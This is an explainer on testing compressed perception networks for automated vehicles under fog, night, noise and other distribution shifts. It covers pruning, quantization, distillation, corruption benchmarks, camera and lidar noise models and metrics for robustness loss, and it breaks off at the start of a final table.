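# Distribution shift and input noise as stress tests for compressed perception networks

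## What compression does to a perception network, and how its inputs can differ from the test set

A perception network is the neural network in an automated car or a robot that turns raw sensor data into a list of nearby objects. The input is a camera image, a cloud of distance measurements from a lidar (a scanner that times reflected laser pulses), or both. Each object in the list has a label, such as "cyclist" or "traffic cone", and usually a box around it and a confidence score. Planning software uses this list to work out how to steer and brake. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such component in the company's driverless cars, a "sensor fusion encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and passes objects to the parts of the system that predict and plan.

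Developers often compress these networks, making them smaller or faster, before putting them in a vehicle. Pruning removes some of the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Quantization stores a network's numbers and computes with them using fewer bits. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. A compressed network can match the original model on a standard test set but do worse than it in fog, at night or with a noisy camera.

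### Why vehicles run compressed networks

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, note that the cost of the vehicle limits its computer's memory, power and heat. Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, report that a driving computer draws from several hundred watts to more than a kilowatt, and that perception usually accounts for the largest part. In an electric car this power comes from the battery, and *SAGE* (2021), an earlier paper on the energy use of driving computers, puts the loss of driving range at up to 11.5% once the heat load is included.

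Response time is a harder constraint. Perception systems typically run at 20 to 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 to 50 milliseconds per frame if the network is to finish one image before the next arrives. *SAGE* sets a looser limit of 100 ms per input, on the reasoning that a machine should react at least as fast as the quickest human driver. It also doubts that a car could send the work to a remote server, since wireless networks are too slow for that. Real vehicles can miss the 100 ms mark. *VAP* (2024), a paper on protecting autonomous machines against computing faults, reports an average computing delay of 164 ms in one vehicle, which could then avoid only objects at least 5 m away. (That must be a slow vehicle. At 100 km/h a car covers about 4.6 m in 164 ms, before the brakes have done anything.)

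Memory limits a network's speed as well as its size, because the chip has to fetch the weights before it can multiply with them. For the 2025 developer kit of its DRIVE AGX Thor car computer, NVIDIA lists 64 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A network with a billion weights in 32-bit floating point (FP32), a common training format, takes up 4 GB. If the chip fetches all the weights 30 times a second, the network uses 120 GB per second, close to half of the bandwidth. With 8-bit integers (INT8), it uses 30 GB per second.

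Xia and colleagues argue that compression alone is not enough, because compressed models that combine camera and lidar data tend either to stay large or to lose too much accuracy in complicated traffic. Their scheme switches between models and frame rates depending on how difficult the scene is, and it cut the energy used for perception by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5. Some of these models are smaller than others, so how a small model performs in bad conditions still matters.

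### Pruning

*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pruning procedure, which starts with a fully trained network. Each round scores every weight for importance, sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and holds them there, then retrains the remaining weights to recover accuracy. If each round removes 40% of the remaining weights, 60% are left after one round, 36% after two and 21.6% after three, for a prune ratio (the share removed) of 78.4%.

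The simplest method scores each weight by its absolute value and removes the smallest weights first. Another method multiplies each weight by the signal that reaches it on a small batch of sample images, so a large weight on a connection that rarely carries a signal scores low. This score depends on the batch, so a connection that carries a signal only in fog will score low if every sample image is sunny.

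Liebenwein and colleagues cite earlier work that pruned 89% of the weights, or 84% of the filters, from an image classifier called ResNet56 without hurting its test accuracy. That work used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, so the figures are weak evidence of how far one can prune a detector for street scenes.

*Unstructured* pruning removes individual low-scoring weights, while *structured* pruning removes whole filters or channels. A filter is the block of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output. Unstructured pruning usually reaches a higher prune ratio for the same accuracy, but it rarely makes the network faster on ordinary chips, which are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and take as long to multiply by zero as by anything else. To skip the zeros, the software must record where the surviving weights are and fetch them from scattered locations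 in memory. *PQuantML* (2026), which presents a compression tool, names this irregular access as the reason that the speed-up is hard to get. The record of positions also takes space. If every surviving 8-bit weight needs an 8-bit position, the scheme saves memory only once more than half the weights are gone. On small processors, layers pruned this way often run slower than unpruned ones unless the prune ratio is extreme, according to *Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

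Structured pruning avoids these problems because it leaves a smaller ordinary network. An early paper, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and Durdanovic, 2016), made this point and reduced the computation in two CIFAR-10 classifiers by up to 34% and 38% using standard software libraries, with accuracy close to the original after retraining. Structured pruning can remove a larger share of the weights than of the units. Irfan and colleagues cut the two hidden layers of a small driving network (one that chooses actions, not a perception network) from 256 units each to 64. This removed three quarters of the hidden units but 92% of the parameters, from 73,986 to 6,210, because the block of weights between the two layers shrinks on both sides. A prune ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts units or parameters.

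One partial exception to the rule about speed is 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which exactly two of every four neighbouring weights stay nonzero. Recent NVIDIA chips have hardware for it. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes such patterns as a middle ground that allows more freedom than removing whole filters but is regular enough for the chip to exploit.

### Quantization

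Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them to a coarse grid. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, give the common symmetric form, which for a weight *w* and *k* bits is

$$q=\mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-2^{k-1},\,2^{k-1}-1\right)$$

Here *s* is the step size of the grid, and "clip" moves any value outside the integer range to the nearest end of the range. The range is −128 to 127 at 8 bits and −8 to 7 at 4 bits. The integer *q* represents the value *s* × *q*.

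Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, and the developer chooses *s* so that this weight maps to the largest integer. At 8 bits, *s* = 1.27/127 = 0.01. A weight of 0.337 becomes round(33.7) = 34, which represents 0.34, an error of 0.003, or just under 1%. At 4 bits, *s* = 1.27/7 ≈ 0.181, and the same weight becomes round(1.86) = 2, which represents 0.363. The error is now 0.026, nearly 8%, and every weight in the layer with magnitude below about 0.09 becomes zero.

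The same formula applies to activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each image. Their range isn't known in advance, so developers estimate it from a sample of images called the calibration set. If a later image produces values outside that range, they are clipped.

Post-training quantization converts a finished network to lower precision without retraining it. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt. It takes more work, and developers normally reserve it for low bit widths.

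Going from FP32 to INT8 cuts memory fourfold and lets a chip process roughly two to four times as much per second, according to NVIDIA's CVPR tutorial *Full-Stack, GPU-Based Acceleration of Deep Learning* (2023). Chipmakers now design chips for even fewer bits. NVIDIA rates Thor at up to 1,000 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 2,000 trillion in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

### Distillation

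Distillation doesn't edit the original model at all. It uses that model as a "teacher" for a second, smaller network, the "student". Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, use the standard recipe for classifiers. For each image the teacher produces a raw score $t_i$ for every class *i*, and the recipe turns the scores into probabilities:

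$$p_i=\frac{e^{t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how even the probabilities are. For example, if the teacher scores a picture of a delivery van 6 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "pedestrian", the probabilities at τ = 1 are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. At τ = 10, the setting Shen and colleagues chose, they are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. These softened probabilities contain more information than the label "car" because they also show that the van looks much more like a truck than like a pedestrian. The student then trains on a weighted sum of its mismatch with the teacher's softened probabilities and its mismatch with the true labels.

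For other kinds of network, the teacher supplies the outputs that the student should produce, such as steering actions. In every case, the student learns only from the images that developers use to train it. If none of them contain fog, training does not push the student to match the teacher's outputs in fog.

Waymo already uses distilled networks in its vehicles. It writes in a post that its teacher models are "too big to run on vehicles" for real-time decisions, and that it distils them into smaller students that run on board. It says the students retain the teachers' superior performance, but the post gives no figures comparing the two in either good or bad weather.

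### Clean data, distribution shift and sensor noise

Clean data is test data from the same conditions as the training data, regardless of how good the images look. If a company trains on dry daytime recordings from one city, its clean data is other dry daytime recordings from that city, held back for testing.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained on and those it is used in. Examples include fog, wet streets at night, snow over the lane markings, another country's ambulances, and a new camera mounted ten centimetres lower than the old one. The objects themselves need not change. Shen and colleagues tested on a collection of 31 kinds of office object with three versions: Amazon product photographs with studio lighting, low-resolution webcam pictures with heavy noise and colour errors, and sharp pictures from a good digital camera. All three versions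 have the same labels, so training a network on one and testing it on another changes only the appearance of the images.

Sensor noise is error that a sensor adds to its signal, such as the grain in an image when a camera amplifies faint light, or jitter in a lidar's distances. It can cause distribution shift if the training data lacked it. For a network trained on plenty of grainy night images, more such images are clean data. Natural noise comes from weather, light and hardware, whereas an adversarial attack is a change someone designs to make the network fail, and needs separate tests.

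Shifts affect some sensors more than others. Xia and colleagues note that camera-based detection gets sharply worse in bad weather and poor light, while lidar is less affected. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says radar works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras. A network that combines sensors may therefore receive one bad input and two good ones, which a test on camera images alone doesn't cover.

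### What an average on clean data leaves out

The standard score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detected box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, commonly by at least half of the two boxes' combined area. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and generally lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class by averaging precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean over the classes. Many benchmarks also average over several overlap requirements.

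Averaging makes mAP convenient but rather insensitive. Suppose that, in a test with ten classes, compression lowers average precision for pedestrians from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises it by 0.01 for each of the other nine. The mAP falls by only 0.001. Averaging over images can similarly hide a loss in one condition. If one image in a hundred is foggy and a compressed classifier gets 20 percentage points fewer of those right, its overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which most developers would attribute to chance. If the test set contains no foggy images, the loss doesn't affect the measured accuracy.

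A network that loses 80% of its weights and keeps its accuracy didn't need those weights for the data on which its accuracy was measured. But developers use clean data to choose what to remove, retrain what is left and decide when to stop, and nothing in that procedure separates useless weights from those that are useful only for rare or degraded inputs. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks can be more brittle than their clean accuracy suggests. Developers have to test a particular compressed network to find out whether it has this problem.

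Before release, developers build test inputs from real recordings and simulated degradations to resemble what the vehicle will encounter. They then measure the original and compressed models on the same inputs, because compression isn't responsible for a drop in performance in fog if the original model's performance drops just as much. If the compressed model loses more, they identify which objects, conditions or compression steps account for the loss, repair the model and measure it again before deciding whether to release it.

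## Choosing and building the test inputs

To build a test set for difficult conditions, developers first list the conditions in which the vehicle will have to work. For a car, these might include night, rain, fog, low sun, a dirty lens, a faulty sensor and a city absent from the training data. Developers can cover each condition with recordings made in it, clean recordings degraded by software, or both.

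Public recordings cover part of the list. Many studies train on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street images from 27 cities, mostly in Germany. Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) point out in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* that most of these images show daytime and good weather, so the set often serves as clean data. ACDC contains similar scenes in fog, rain and snow, and at night. BDD100K contains 100,000 driving videos with labels for weather and time of day. EuroCity Persons has 47,300 images from 31 European cities, many taken at night.

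| Condition | Recorded data | Simulated version | What the simulation tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night | ACDC, BDD100K, EuroCity Persons | Darker image plus sensor noise | Headlights, street lamps, reflections |
| Rain | ACDC, BDD100K | Streaks; missing and false lidar points | Spray, wet roads that mirror lights |
| Fog | ACDC | Haze that thickens with distance | Patchy fog, halos around lamps |
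| Low sun | The developer's own drives | Glare, overexposure | Long shadows, silhouettes |
| Dirty lens | Drives with a deliberately soiled lens | Droplets or debris over part of the image | Thin films of dried dirt |
| Sensor fault | Bench tests of failing units | Noise, wrong pixels, missing frames | Faults that come and go |
| New city | Drives in that city | None of the standard corruptions | Signs, vehicles and buildings |

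Developers can search their logs for low sun by calculating the sun's angle from the time and the car's position and heading. A new city needs real recordings, because image filters can't produce things like another country's ambulances. Sensor faults rarely turn up in logs, but an engineer who knows how a fault garbles the signal can reproduce it in software.

### The common corruptions benchmark and its driving versions

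Most simulated tests descend from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for training classifiers, and applied 15 corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete photons; and impulse noise, isolated wrong pixels such as bit errors cause.
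- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom (a camera moving rapidly towards an object).
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 degraded versions of every photograph. Some corruptions also vary randomly within a severity. For fog, the software generates a new cloud texture for each image. The texture doesn't depend on distance, so it obscures a car at 10 m as much as one at 100 m, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more.

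In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the code to images of any size and made a driving version, Cityscapes-C. Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, scored an mAP of 0.364 on the clean images and an average of 0.122 on the corrupted ones. They also tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog's effect depends on the distance to each point in the scene. In the usual model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from distance *d* is $e^{-\beta d}$, where β is the attenuation coefficient, and scattered daylight replaces the rest. At the strongest setting, β = 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light gets through from 50 m away and 14% from 100 m. The detector scored 0.302, 0.251 and 0.187 at the three fog strengths.

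Severity levels can't be reliably compared across corruption types. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that changed pixel values more tended, if anything, to hurt the detector less. Fog changes almost every pixel but leaves edges in place, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but does great damage. Developers therefore can't make two corruptions equally hard by matching the size of the pixel change.

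### DRIVE-C

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied the same idea to video. An action camera behind a windscreen recorded ten clips in Michigan in April 2026, seven by day and three at night. Each clip has 128 frames and lasts about 4.3 seconds. Aher then applied 12 degradations to each clip at five severities, producing 600 corrupted clips.

| Degradation | How the software generates it |
| --- | --- |
| Fog | Uniform scattering that lowers contrast and the sense of depth |
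| Rain | Streaks at an angle that depends on motion |
| Snow | Particles of varying brightness |
| Glare | Bright areas that bleed into their surroundings |
| Motion blur | Smearing along the direction of travel |
| Defocus | Circular blur |
| Lens occlusion | Droplets or debris over part of the view |
| Low light | Darkening with amplified noise |
| Sensor noise | Gaussian noise on each pixel |
| Overexposure | Higher gain, until highlights turn white |
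| Underexposure | Lower gain, until shadows turn black |
| JPEG compression | Block patterns at falling quality settings |

Severity has five levels, with values of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. Level 1 is barely visible and level 5 seriously impairs the view. The software converts the severity value into the parameters of each effect, such as rain density or blur length, and stores them with the clip so that others can reproduce it. Each clip also has a "sensor health" score, but the software computes it from the severity and a fixed weight for the degradation, so it does not measure the damage independently.

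The clips come without boxes around objects, but each corrupted clip lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, so a developer who labels the 1,280 clean frames also has labels for all 76,800 corrupted ones. The small number of scenes is harder to work around. Neighbouring frames show the same cars and pedestrians, so the set is statistically closer to ten examples than to a thousand. A developer can use it to find that a compressed model fails in glare, but not to get a good estimate of how often.

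Fog severity can be defined by visibility, which is more meaningful than a number from 1 to 5 because developers can compare it with weather records for the area where the vehicle will drive. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested an NVIDIA driving model with visibility set to roughly 500 m for light haze and 100 m for dense fog. They also degraded all camera views at once, as real fog would.

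### Lidar

Rain and snow do more to a lidar scan than dim it. Some pulses never return, so points go missing, and others bounce off a snowflake and produce a point where there is no object. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, simulate both effects with a physical model of particles in the beam. A trained network then predicts the strength of the remaining returns, guided by the formula

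$$I=\frac{\rho\cos\theta}{R}\,e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where ρ is the reflectance of the surface, θ the angle at which the beam strikes it, *R* its distance and α the attenuation coefficient of the weather. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse has to travel out and back. With α = 0.02 per metre and a target at 50 m, attenuation leaves 14% of the signal, against 37% for a camera that receives light over the same 50 m once.

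Their dataset suite, LADS, provides snow and rain versions of scans from several public collections, with file names and formats unchanged so that the existing labels still work. A pedestrian whose points have all vanished therefore still has a box in the label file, though no detector could find that pedestrian from the scan alone. Developers should decide before testing whether failing to detect such a pedestrian counts as a miss. LADS also contains only lidar data. To test a network that combines sensors, developers have to add snow to the matching camera images themselves, and a severity of 3 in the image software may not match the snowfall in the lidar simulation.

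### Gaussian and shot noise, for one pixel

The two basic noise corruptions have short formulas. As *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) gives them, for a pixel value *x* scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white),

$$x_{\text{Gauss}}=\mathrm{clip}\left(x+\mathcal N(0,c^2),\,0,\,1\right)$$

$$x_{\text{shot}}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x)}{\lambda},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The first formula adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation *c*. In ImageNet-C, *c* is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at the five severities. The second formula imitates photon counting by drawing a random count based on the pixel's actual brightness, where λ is the average number of photons that a white pixel would collect. The benchmark's code sets λ to 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3, so a higher severity means less light.

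A dark pixel with grey level 51 out of 255 has *x* = 0.2. At severity 3, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, or 46 grey levels. A draw one standard deviation up raises the pixel to 0.38, or grey level 97. If the draw is 1.5 standard deviations down, the sum is −0.07, which the formula clips to 0. About 13% of such pixels end up black. Clipping also brightens deep shadows, because it cuts off only the downward draws. For example, a pixel at 0.05 comes out at 0.10 on average.

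For shot noise with $\lambda$ = 12, a pixel with *x* = 0.2 has an expected count of 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 photons. A draw of 4 gives 4/12 = 0.33, or grey level 85. The probability of a zero count, which turns the pixel black, is $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%. The standard deviation of the pixel value is $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$ = 0.13, or 33 grey levels. For a bright pixel with *x* = 0.8, it's 66 grey levels.

### Why noise at the sensor looks different

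Both formulas add noise to a finished image, but in a camera the noise enters first and the processing comes afterwards. The sensor's raw output is proportional to the light it receives. *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) gives the variance of its noise as

$$\sigma^2=\lambda_{\text{shot}}\,x+\lambda_{\text{read}}$$

The first term is shot noise and the second is read noise from the electronics, which is there even in the dark.

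The camera then changes this noise. Each sensor pixel measures only one colour, so the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. According to *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), this makes the errors of neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and colour correction then mixes the errors between colour channels. The noise therefore appears as blotches instead of independent specks. Sharpening and clipping add further noise, according to *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022).

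The tone curve, which brightens dark areas to suit human eyes and screens, has a large effect on noise. This example assumes a simple curve in which the finished value is the raw value to the power 1/2.2, and a noisy sensor with $\lambda_{\text{shot}}$ = 0.002 and $\lambda_{\text{read}}$ = 0.0001. The dark pixel from before (finished value 0.2) has a raw value of 0.029 and raw noise of 0.013. The bright one (0.8) has a raw value of 0.61 and raw noise of 0.036, nearly three times as much. But the curve multiplies small differences by 3.1 at the dark pixel's value and by 0.6 at the bright one's, so the dark pixel is noisier in the finished image.

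| Standard deviation in grey levels, before clipping | Dark pixel (51) | Bright pixel (204) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 46 | 46 |
| Shot noise, severity 3 | 33 | 66 |
| Sensor noise after the tone curve | 10 | 5.5 |

Adding shot noise to a finished image thus gets the pattern of noise across bright and dark areas backwards, even though the formula is physically correct. This matters at night, when pedestrians are usually in the dark part of the image.

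The choice of noise can change which model looks better. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested networks that assign a class to every pixel, scored from 0 to 1 by the overlap between predicted and true areas. Besides the usual corruptions they used a camera-like noise that is stronger in dark regions. Under Gaussian noise an older network, DilatedNet, narrowly beat their largest model, by 0.156 to 0.149. Under the camera-like noise it lost by 0.354 to 0.502. (Both models scored much higher with the camera-like noise, but the study didn't match the strengths of the two, so that difference says little about realism.)

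To tie severity to a real sensor, developers can point the vehicle's camera at a grey chart, take repeated raw frames at several light levels, and plot each pixel's variance against its mean. A straight line fitted to the points has slope $\lambda_{\text{shot}}$ and intercept $\lambda_{\text{read}}$. Both depend on the camera's gain, or ISO setting, and *MSSIDD* (2024), a dataset of simulated noise for several sensors, expresses them as functions of ISO. Developers can check driving logs for the ISO settings the camera uses at night. They could use the noise level at the typical setting as the mild severity and the level at the highest setting as the severe one.

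*Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) recommends adding the noise to the raw frame and then running the frame through the camera's own processing. Where only finished images exist, developers can approximately reverse the processing, add the noise and process the image again. Recorded frames already contain some noise, and since variances add, the variance of the added noise should be the target variance minus the existing variance.

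Such measurements may show that the standard severities are too harsh. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels as typical of a camera sensor. In ImageNet-C, the standard deviation is about 20 at severity 1 and 97 at severity 5.

### Do simulated corruptions predict real ones?

In simulation, the developer can keep the scene, the objects and their labels the same while changing one thing, so any change in the score comes from the corruption. Recorded data rarely allows this. A foggy recording differs from a sunny one in its traffic and streets as well as its weather, and the weather labels can be misleading. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K and found almost no loss on "rainy" ones (0.278 against 0.276), but many of those images showed only wet roads. The loss at night was larger, with a detector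 trained on daytime images falling from 0.300 to 0.215.

Recordings are realistic, and the evidence that simulation can replace them is mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, comparing their scores under the 15 simulated corruptions with their scores on ACDC. The correlation between the two averages was 0.759, and they conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. But the correlation varied widely between single conditions. It was 0.867 between simulated and real snow, but only 0.349 between simulated and real fog, and 0.270 between simulated brightness changes and real night. Squaring the last two correlations shows that the simulations account for only 12% of the variation between models in fog and 7% at night. Simulated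 frost predicted real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

Even the high average correlation could arise partly because better models do better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) accounted for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by testing whether a model did better under a shift than its clean accuracy would predict. Across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, they found that robustness to simulated shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. However, their natural shifts were mostly new collections of photographs and video frames rather than changes in weather.

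Michaelis and colleagues found that an improvement on synthetic corruptions carried over only partly to real night images. They added copies of the training images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which teaches a network to rely less on texture. This raised the detector's score on Cityscapes-C from 0.122 to 0.172, recovering about a fifth of the loss caused by the corruptions. On real night images from BDD100K, the same method raised the score from 0.215 to 0.225, recovering about an eighth of the loss.

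These comparisons are all between different models or training methods. A release test compares a model with its own compressed version, and a high correlation across models doesn't guarantee that the gap between those two will be the same in simulated and real fog. It seems sensible to use simulation to explore many conditions and severities, and to check the important results on recordings, especially for fog and night.

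### Keeping test corruptions out of training

A network usually does well on a corruption it was trained on, so its score there is weak evidence of how it will handle corruptions it hasn't seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. They supply four others for tuning, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) shows how to report an overlap between training and test corruptions honestly. One of its models was trained on Gaussian noise at exactly the five ImageNet-C strengths, so the paper also gives results with the whole noise group left out.

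Compression creates more ways for this kind of leakage to happen. Test corruptions can appear in the images used to retrain a pruned network, the batch used to score its weights, the calibration set for a quantized network, or the images used to train a student to imitate its teacher. Leakage can also happen through selection, if a developer tries twenty prune ratios and keeps the one that does best on the test corruptions.

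A company that expects fog should train on foggy images and test on different ones, preferably recorded in real fog, or at least generated with different simulation software. Frames from one drive should all go into training or all into testing, since otherwise the same parked cars will appear in both.

### Severities and combinations

Many studies test at a single severity to save work. Agnihotri and colleagues used only level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations, leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object completely. Those are good reasons to avoid the extremes, but testing one level can't show where a model starts to fail. In the tests by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, noise of 10, 30, 50 and 70 grey levels raised the average error of the planned path from 2.00 m to 2.01, 2.07, 2.16 and 2.30 m.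 They fit a straight line to these results, although the error rose by more at each step. A test at 30 alone would have found the 7 cm increase but missed the faster growth at higher noise levels. A compressed model might likewise perform as well as the original at low severities and fall behind only at higher ones.

A corruption that is too strong is useless for comparing models. In Cygert and Czyżewski's study on Cityscapes, the models trained without noisy images, pruned or not, all scored 0.0 under medium noise. Kamann and Rother averaged only the first three noise severities because the damage was so great. Testers can first run the original model to find corruption levels at which its score has clearly fallen but is still well above zero, and a person should check that the objects remain visible. If the original model fails at a noise level that the real sensor produces, that is a serious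 problem in itself.

The standard benchmarks also apply one corruption at a time, while a real car may encounter rain, darkness and a dirty lens together. Testing every combination is impractical because even the 12 degradations in DRIVE-C form 66 pairs, or 1,650 combinations with five severities for each degradation. Developers can test only the combinations that occur in weather records and driving logs. Adding simulated rain or glare to recorded night images, as three of the DRIVE-C clips allow, produces some of these with little effort. Fully simulated combinations should apply the effects in the order they would affect a real image: fog, droplets on the lens, blur, sensor noise, then image compression. If the software adds noise before blur, the blur smooths the noise away and makes the test easier than the real condition.

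## Measuring what compression costs under shift

Once the test inputs exist, developers run the original and the compressed model on the same clean images and the same shifted ones, which gives four scores. Take an invented detector with these mAPs:

| | Clean data | Under shift | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Compressed model | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 45% |
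| Gap between them | 0.10 | 0.08 | | |

The shift alone lowers the original model's score by 0.20, or 40%, and the compressed model's by 0.18, or 45%. The effect of compression under shift is the gap between the two models on the shifted images, which is 0.08, compared with 0.10 on clean images. The compressed model is therefore worse in both conditions, but it loses less to the shift in absolute terms and more in relative terms. A supplier could correctly quote the absolute losses and call the compressed model more robust, while a critic could correctly quote the relative losses and call it less robust.

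### Excess error

The absolute drop has a formal version. Liebenwein and colleagues define a network's excess error as its error on shifted data minus its error on clean data:

$$e(\theta,\mathcal D')=L_{\mathcal D'}(\theta)-L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ is the average loss of the network with weights θ on the clean data $\mathcal D$, and $L_{\mathcal D'}(\theta)$ is its average loss on the shifted data $\mathcal D'$. For a classifier, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so each average is an error rate. A detector has no single error rate, but 1 − mAP can be used instead. The original model then has an excess error *e* of 0.20, and the compressed one has an *ê* of 0.18.

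The difference in excess error, *ê* − *e*, is −0.02. It connects the two gaps in the table:

$$\underbrace{0.08}_{\text{gap under shift}}=\underbrace{0.10}_{\text{gap on clean data}}+\underbrace{(-0.02)}_{\hat e-e}$$

If the difference is zero, the clean test correctly measured the performance lost to compression on the shifted data. If it is positive, the clean test understated that loss, which is the risk of releasing a model based on its clean score. In this example the difference is slightly negative, but this is not very reassuring, because the compressed model had a lower clean score and so less room to fall. A network that detected nothing would have an excess error of zero and a difference of −0.20.

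### Averages over corruptions, and relative drops

A test usually covers many corruptions and severities. Michaelis and colleagues average over all of them to get the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and divide by the clean score to get the relative performance (rPC):

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{N_cN_s}\sum_{c,s}P_{c,s}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

$P_{c,s}$ is the score under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and there are $N_c$ corruptions with $N_s$ severities each. The relative drop is 1 − rPC. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein, 2024) uses mPC to compare pruned classifiers with their originals.

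Suppose the shifted scores in the example are averages over fog, darkness and sensor noise. The original model scores 0.36, 0.30 and 0.24, for an mPC of 0.30. The compressed model scores 0.33, 0.25 and 0.08, for an mPC of 0.22. Most of the 0.08 gap comes from noise, where the compressed model's score is two thirds lower than the original's. The average also weights every corruption equally, regardless of how often the vehicle encounters it, so developers need the separate scores as well.

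Relative drops tend to make weaker models look less robust. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs with several sizes of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The model with the smallest backbone scored 0.363 on clean images and lost 0.181 under corruption. The model with the largest scored 0.413 and lost 0.179. Both lost about the same amount, but the larger model had an rPC of 57%, compared with 50% for the smaller one, because its clean score was higher. Compression that lowers the clean score puts a model at the same disadvantage.

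A relative figure also depends on whether it is calculated from scores or errors. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting networks and divided the rise in counting error under corruption by the error on clean images. If we apply this method to the invented detector, with 1 − mAP as the error, the error rises from 0.50 to 0.70 (40%) for the original and from 0.60 to 0.78 (30%) for the compressed model. The compressed model now looks more robust in relative terms too.

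Dividing by a small clean error also makes the relative figure sensitive to small changes. The typical clean error was about 8 people on one of Hasan and Peng's datasets and 63 on another. Converting the networks from FP32 to 16-bit floating point hardly changed them, and it moved the relative figure by more than one percentage point in only 4 of 104 comparisons. All four were on the dataset with the small errors.

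The original ImageNet-C benchmark used a third model as the yardstick. Its corruption error divides a network's error, summed over the five severities, by that of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. A relative version first subtracts the clean error from both:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

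The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), suggested that robustness itself had declined on the relative measure from AlexNet to the later ResNet, although ResNet made fewer errors on the corrupted images. In the 2019 version, Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the change as negligible. For a release test, the natural baseline is the original model. Against that baseline, the hypothetical compressed model has a corruption error of 0.78/0.70 = 1.11 and a relative corruption error of 0.18/0.20 = 0.90.

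### Which figure answers which question

| Safety question | Figure | Invented detector |
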